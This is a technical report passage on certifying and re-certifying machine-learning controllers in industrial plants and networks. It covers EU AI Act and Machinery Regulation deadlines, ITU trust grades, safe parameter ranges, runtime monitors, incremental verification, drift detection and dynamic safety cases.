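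High-risk AI systems do not always need an outside assessor. The new regulation lists the kinds of AI for which the EU will designate independent assessors. Biometrics is the only use from the Act's own high-risk list that appears there. Critical infrastructure is on the Act's list but not the new one, so a company that supplies a model for a power grid will assess its own product. Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedure in the law on their type of product, and some may assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has formally recognised) for all the requirements.

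### Machinery goes its own way

Robots and presses were originally going to be covered by both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament proposed moving every product law of this kind to the part of the Act where the AI requirements do not apply directly. An April paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support for this among member states. The final compromise moved only the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

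The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for the new requirements exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. Robot makers will have a single set of rules, though the Commission has until August 2028 to bring the AI requirements into force. A company that sells the same camera for use in presses and lifts will still have to follow two laws.

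### Arguments over the delay

The original dates were August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for products, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The EU's main reason is that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were all late. The European Parliament also describes the delay as a way to have standards and support in place first. The delay can be defended on safety as well as commercial grounds, because without an agreed standard, a supplier cannot know what evidence will be enough, and an assessor has weak grounds for rejecting a poor safety case.

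FoxxeLabs, a small company, objects in *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap* that AI built into physical products, where failures can injure people, gets the later date. It says the two dates are a full year apart, but they are eight months apart. The safety gap is also smaller than the title suggests, because existing product law still applies. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", though people may disagree about whether that includes a network whose parameters no longer change.

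The delay is defensible while the standards are missing, but the open-ended exemption for systems already on sale is much harder to justify, at least for new units. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a grid model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares owners from replacing equipment that works, but it also rewards suppliers who rush a product out in November 2027 and discourages them from improving it later.

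The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are not ready by then. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027 between enforcing requirements without an agreed way to meet them and postponing them a second time.

### Trust in autonomous telecommunication networks

Telecommunications has gone about this differently, by trying to measure trust. ITU's *Concepts and principles of trust for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2024) (IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G) defines trust in such a network as a measurable degree of confidence in letting it govern itself with little or no human intervention. The "trustor" is whoever has the authority to allow this, normally the operator, and the "trustee" is the network. The trustor considers the result of an evaluation, together with more subjective factors, and chooses one of six grades:

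| Grade | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Fully trust | The network may govern itself in all situations until the next evaluation |
| Highly trust | It may do so in some situations, at specified times |
| Tend to trust | It may do so in only a few situations, at specified times |
| Tend to distrust | The provider should improve it |
| Highly distrust | The provider should make critical improvements |
| Fully distrust | The provider should rebuild it |

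ITU's *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2022) describes how to evaluate a network's trustworthiness. The trustor can start an evaluation, or the network can start one to demonstrate its trustworthiness. Testers measure detailed indicators, combine them into broader scores for qualities such as accuracy, resilience and controllability, and calculate an overall result from those scores. They can do this on the live network or in a digital twin. Evaluations should continue after the operator has granted autonomy, which is an advantage over a fixed five-year certificate.

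However, a trust score is weak evidence of safety. ITU gives safety no higher priority than its other four principles, which include explainability and equitability. If an operator averaged the five, a network that scored 40% for safety and 100% for everything else would get 88%. ITU requires a trusted network to achieve all five, so a separate minimum for each would be closer to its intention than an average. Even then, an electricity company could not work out from a percentage how often a command to a substation will arrive late, whereas a SIL 2 rating specifies how often a safety function may fail.

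Neither document is binding. ITU describes the one on concepts as informative and places mandatory provisions outside its scope. That document leaves the decision to the operator. The law also does not require an operator to obtain TM Forum's Level 4 validation before running a network autonomously.

In the EU, the AI Act will impose binding requirements on safety components in critical digital infrastructure from December 2027, but suppliers will assess their own compliance. The July changes also exclude products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, provided these do not affect health and safety. An application that saves energy by reducing a mast's power at night would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because its purpose is efficiency. If a substation depended on that mast, however, a failure might endanger people, and the rules might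 then apply.

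## Keeping evidence valid after the model or the plant changes

A proof, test record or certificate applies to one version of a controller in one plant. The safety case for the water tank relied on a year's log, a calculated threshold and 3,000 test demands. A retrained model or a new pump would undermine only some of that evidence. Redoing all of it after each change would be slow, so engineers need to know which evidence each change affects.

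### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example on the tank | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The learned controller gets new parameters | Hazard analysis, override threshold, tests of the monitor and valve | Proofs about the network, failure-free hours, estimate of overrides per year |
| Software update | The controller's computer gets a new operating system | Proofs about the network's mathematics | Proofs about compiled code, hardware-in-the-loop tests, timing measurements |
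| Altered equipment | The owner fits a larger inlet pump | Proofs that the code does not crash | Plant model, every proof or threshold that uses it, hazard analysis, tests of the whole loop |
| Drift | The valve closes more slowly as it wears | Claims whose margins cover the new conditions | Claims whose assumptions have failed, and tests run under the old conditions |

Even a minor software update can affect safety. If a new operating system delays the monitor's command by two seconds, the override threshold has to drop by 10 cm. Changes also tend to happen together, since an owner who fits a larger pump will probably retrain the controller to use it.

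Retraining, updates and new equipment are all planned, so a company can require new evidence before they take effect. Drift has no clear starting point, so a person or an automated system has to monitor for it.

### Updates every 30 days, assessments of 90

Suppose a supplier releases a retrained model every 30 days and each reassessment takes 90 days. Assessment of version 1 starts on day 0 and finishes on day 90, just as version 4 comes out. If the assessor takes one version at a time and always picks the newest, version 4 goes next and versions 2 and 3 are never assessed. The approved model in use is always between 90 and 180 days old. Three teams working in parallel could assess every version, but each version would still be 90 days old on approval.

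The operator can freeze the model, run an unassessed version, or limit what an update can alter. Freezing keeps the evidence valid for as long as the plant stays the same, so it suits a vessel whose insulation ages over years better than a mobile network whose traffic patterns may change within months. Running an unassessed version gives up the evidence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that full revalidation is often impractical because of the computation required, the delay or the loss of access to the training data. When neither freezing nor full revalidation is practical, the remaining option is to limit what the update can alter.

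### Approving a range of parameters in advance

Engineers can prove that every parameter value in a range is safe, then restrict retraining to that range. The tiny network from the discussion of proofs set the valve's opening rate as *2 × max(0, a − b)*, where *a − b* was at most 0.5, and the rate had to stay below 1.2. If the weight of 2 can vary between 1.7 and 2.3, the highest possible rate is 2.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, so every weight in the range meets the requirement. If retraining later proposes a weight of 2.6, the software sets it to 2.3, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof.

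Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend this to all of a network's parameters at once. Their method searches for a large region of safe parameters and moves any proposed update back inside it, whatever data or training method produced the update. Finding the largest possible region is intractable, so the method uses simple shapes such as boxes. A box can be large and still leave little room in the directions that would improve the controller. Each additional task has its own safe region, and updates must stay where all the regions overlap.

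Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to reinforcement learning. Engineers first identify every situation in which some action is unsafe. The tool then finds a box of parameters within which the network always prefers a safe action, and it clips the parameters to that box after every training step. The researchers tested this on a small grid game in which software crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. They trained it on one layout, retrained it on another, and then put it back on the first:

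| Retraining method | Safe runs on the original layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

On the largest grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse at the new task. It also requires a finite list of situations, so engineers would have to divide a continuous quantity such as pressure into steps. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the original task, not holes in the new layout. In a plant, the method would suit a new objective for the same equipment, such as using more steam at night when it is cheap, but it would not show that the controller is safe with a larger pump.

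### A fixed monitor around a changing controller

With runtime assurance, retraining the model invalidates the estimate of how often the tank needs an override, but not the proof of the tank's override threshold.

The tank's safety case allowed ten overrides a year, which just met the target of 0.01 overflows. Suppose a new version runs for its full 30 days without needing an override. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its rate is:

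*3 ÷ (30/365) ≈ 36 overrides a year*

The bound on overflows is then 0.036 a year, more than three times the target, and the next update resets the count. The owner could compensate by showing that the protection is more reliable, which would take about 11,000 test demands without a failure instead of 3,000.

An easier solution is to count the overrides and return the tank to conventional control when they reach a yearly limit. This enforces the limit for every version, so no version needs a long record. The limit has to be somewhat below ten, to leave room for overrides that the conventional controller needs.

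### Reusing earlier proofs

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records how the original proof divided a network's behaviour into cases and starts from the most useful divisions when the network's parameters change. In a small worked example, this reduced the bounding calculations from nine to three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a best case of 43 times. IVAN still checks the whole property, so its result is as strong as a new proof, but the updated network must have the same arrangement of neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers cases where the network stays the same but the property or the range of inputs changes.

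Faster proofs shorten the 90-day delay by less than one might expect from these figures, because they don't reduce the time spent on testing, reading and signing. If computing takes ten of the 90 days, a 3.8-fold speed-up saves about a week. When the model finished assessment, two newer versions would already exist and a third would be due within days.

Other methods reuse a certificate when the surroundings change. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider a certificate that guarantees success with probability *ρ*. It assigns a number to each state, at most 1 where the system starts and higher where danger is nearer. If the plant's behaviour changes in a known set of states, the guarantee becomes:

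*new probability = min(ρ, 1 − 1/c)*

Here *c* is the lowest number that the certificate assigns to any changed state. If *c* is below 1, no guarantee remains. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot had a certified 0.88 chance of moving safely between two rooms. After something changed in a third room, the certified chance fell to 0.70, which corresponds to a *c* of about 3.3. This new guarantee holds whatever happens in the third room, because the calculation relies only on the robot seldom going there. The method needed about a thousandth of the computation of complete recertification. But the permitted chance of failure rose from 12% to 30%, so a certificate can remain valid after a change and still be too weak to use.

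*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for handling a newly discovered unsafe region. The tool draws a box around the region and keeps the old controller and barrier certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to repair the certificate alone, then adjusts the controller as well, and retrains locally if both attempts fail. It then checks that the system can cross the edge of the box safely in both directions. In tests with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average, whereas retraining from scratch usually failed. When retraining worked, the repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repaired controllers performed 16.2% worse than the originals.

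This kind of repair might suit the steam vessel if chemists discovered that the liquid heats itself above a certain temperature, provided the rest of the plant model was still right. Both methods depend on the change being local. A larger pump changes how the tank behaves at every level, so little can be reused.

### Detecting drift

Drift detection compares the plant's behaviour with the assumptions behind the evidence. On the steam vessel, it could work as follows:

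1. Each second, the software predicts the next pressure from the plant model and subtracts the prediction from the reading.
2. Every hour, it averages these errors.
3. Engineers record how much the averages vary during validated operation. Here they centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 bar.
4. The software raises an alarm when an hourly average exceeds a threshold.
5. Staff find out whether the sensor, the plant or the model is at fault.

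A lower threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. The figures below assume that the averages follow a normal distribution, each hour is independent of the last, and only readings above the prediction matter.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a sudden shift of 0.01 bar | Average delay after a sudden shift of 0.015 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
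| 0.01 bar | 44 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 0.015 bar | 31 days | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.02 bar | 3.6 years | 44 hours | 6 hours |

The middle threshold seems reasonable for a plant whose staff can investigate one false alarm a month. In practice, neighbouring hours are similar because a cold night affects all of them, so engineers should measure the false-alarm rate on real data.

The threshold for returning to conventional control should come from the safety proof. Suppose the proof for the learned controller assumes that no one-second prediction is wrong by more than 0.05 bar, and that errors in validated operation stayed within 0.03 bar. A single error above 0.05 bar breaks the assumption, so the software should hand over control at once. If drift adds 0.001 bar to the errors each day, they will pass this limit after about 20 days. An hourly alarm set at 0.015 bar would almost certainly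 sound within the first ten days, leaving at least ten more to investigate. That is enough time to replace a faulty sensor, but if the model needs retraining and a 90-day reassessment, the plant will spend more than two months under conventional control.

This method can detect drift only in situations that occur at the plant. A valve that has become slow to close in an emergency causes no prediction error until it has to close quickly, so periodic tests are still necessary.

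### Safety cases that change during operation

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose that people and software should keep producing evidence for as long as a system runs. Engineers can gather evidence beforehand about the parts that uncertainty hardly affects, but the rest has to come from measurements during operation. Their ten requirements include tracking the sources of uncertainty, leaving the system's normal work undisturbed and recording evidence in a form that people can audit. The most demanding requirement is that the safety case must be updated before the system does anything that the previous version did not cover. Drift can violate this requirement without any deliberate change, so the system also needs a safe fallback.

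Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, turned these ideas into a method called ENTRUST. Before deployment, engineers verify a model of the controller and write a safety case with gaps for facts they cannot yet know. During operation, the software measures those facts and calculates which of the available configurations meet the requirements. It switches to the cheapest of these and fills the gaps with the results. The researchers tried it on two systems:

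| | Underwater survey vehicle | Currency-trading system |
|---|---|---|
| What the software can change | Speed, and which of three sensors are on | The provider of each of six services, with two to choose from |
| Main requirements | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90% of runs succeed, with a response within 5 seconds |
| Fallback if it finds no solution in 2 seconds | Stop moving | Make no trade |
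| Computing time for a recheck | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

When two of the vehicle's sensors degraded, the software switched to the third and slowed the vehicle from 2.8 to 2.1 metres a second. With its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only seven accurate measurements every 10 metres. Checking each property before deployment took less than 12 minutes.

These results show that, for fairly easy systems, software can update part of a safety case in seconds instead of months. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services, which limits the method to hundreds of configurations. The changes were simulated, and neither system had a learned controller. Both systems could also fall back on doing nothing, which a power grid cannot do. The method assumes that the requirements are correct, so it would not have revealed that the tank supplies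 a fire main.

### Who checks the tool

A tool that updates a safety case can also put a false claim into it. Weyns and colleagues require evidence for the tools and human activities involved. For example, they say that a program used to verify models during operation would need certification for that use. In ENTRUST, the evidence for the software that runs the controller comes from tests, so the formal results depend partly on software that nobody has proved correct.

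A separate proof checker would catch errors in the tool's reasoning, but not bad measurements. If a faulty sensor reports that a failing pump is healthy, the tool's proof will be logically correct but based on a false assumption about the pump's condition.

It would be sensible to let the tool withdraw permission on its own but not extend it. A wrong extension can cause an accident, whereas a wrong withdrawal usually reduces efficiency somewhat if the fallback is safe. Calinescu and colleagues keep every version of the safety case, so a person can examine a major change before endorsing it. Zheng and colleagues similarly want specifications to have version numbers and to change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions, though they list certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem.

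### Changes that need no fresh approval

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper from the research centre CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

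The Act leaves room for changes within approved bounds, and a proven range of parameters looks like a good way to define those bounds. Nobody has tested this approach yet, because the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest. The functional safety report TR 5469 is stricter, because it allows a model that can affect safety to learn only during development.

EU guidance on product rules also lets a company skip repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. A record of which evidence depends on which assumption could therefore save both legal and engineering work.

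It is unclear whether some of the most common updates require reassessment. Schnurr's examples are routine retraining on fresh data, a threshold adjusted through the supplier's own settings, and a new version of an underlying general-purpose model. He recommends listing which changes do and do not require reassessment. Apple and Microsoft, which are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, would benefit from predictable rules, as would assessors. Suppliers can also choose to cover a broader range of changes in the first assessment, which costs more at the start but saves reassessments later.

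If a plant owner retrains a supplier's model and the result is a substantial modification, the owner legally becomes the provider and must have the retrained model assessed. Orrick notes that a substantial modification also ends the exemption for critical-infrastructure systems sold before December 2027.

Other laws have similar tests for substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation's test applies from January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act has one for the security of digital products, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. A supplier may therefore soon have to put one software update through two or three legal tests. The European Commission's non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, announced in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, covers substantial modification among other subjects.

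Each of these tests covers only one product at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarm thresholds. An update to the first system, covered by its approved plan for changes, shifts the scores outside the range on which the others were validated. Those systems may then perform worse even though nobody has modified them. The same could happen if a pre-approved update to a demand forecast changed the set points sent to the steam vessel. The controller's supplier might never hear of the update, so the owner should monitor the pressure and also check the controller's inputs for drift.
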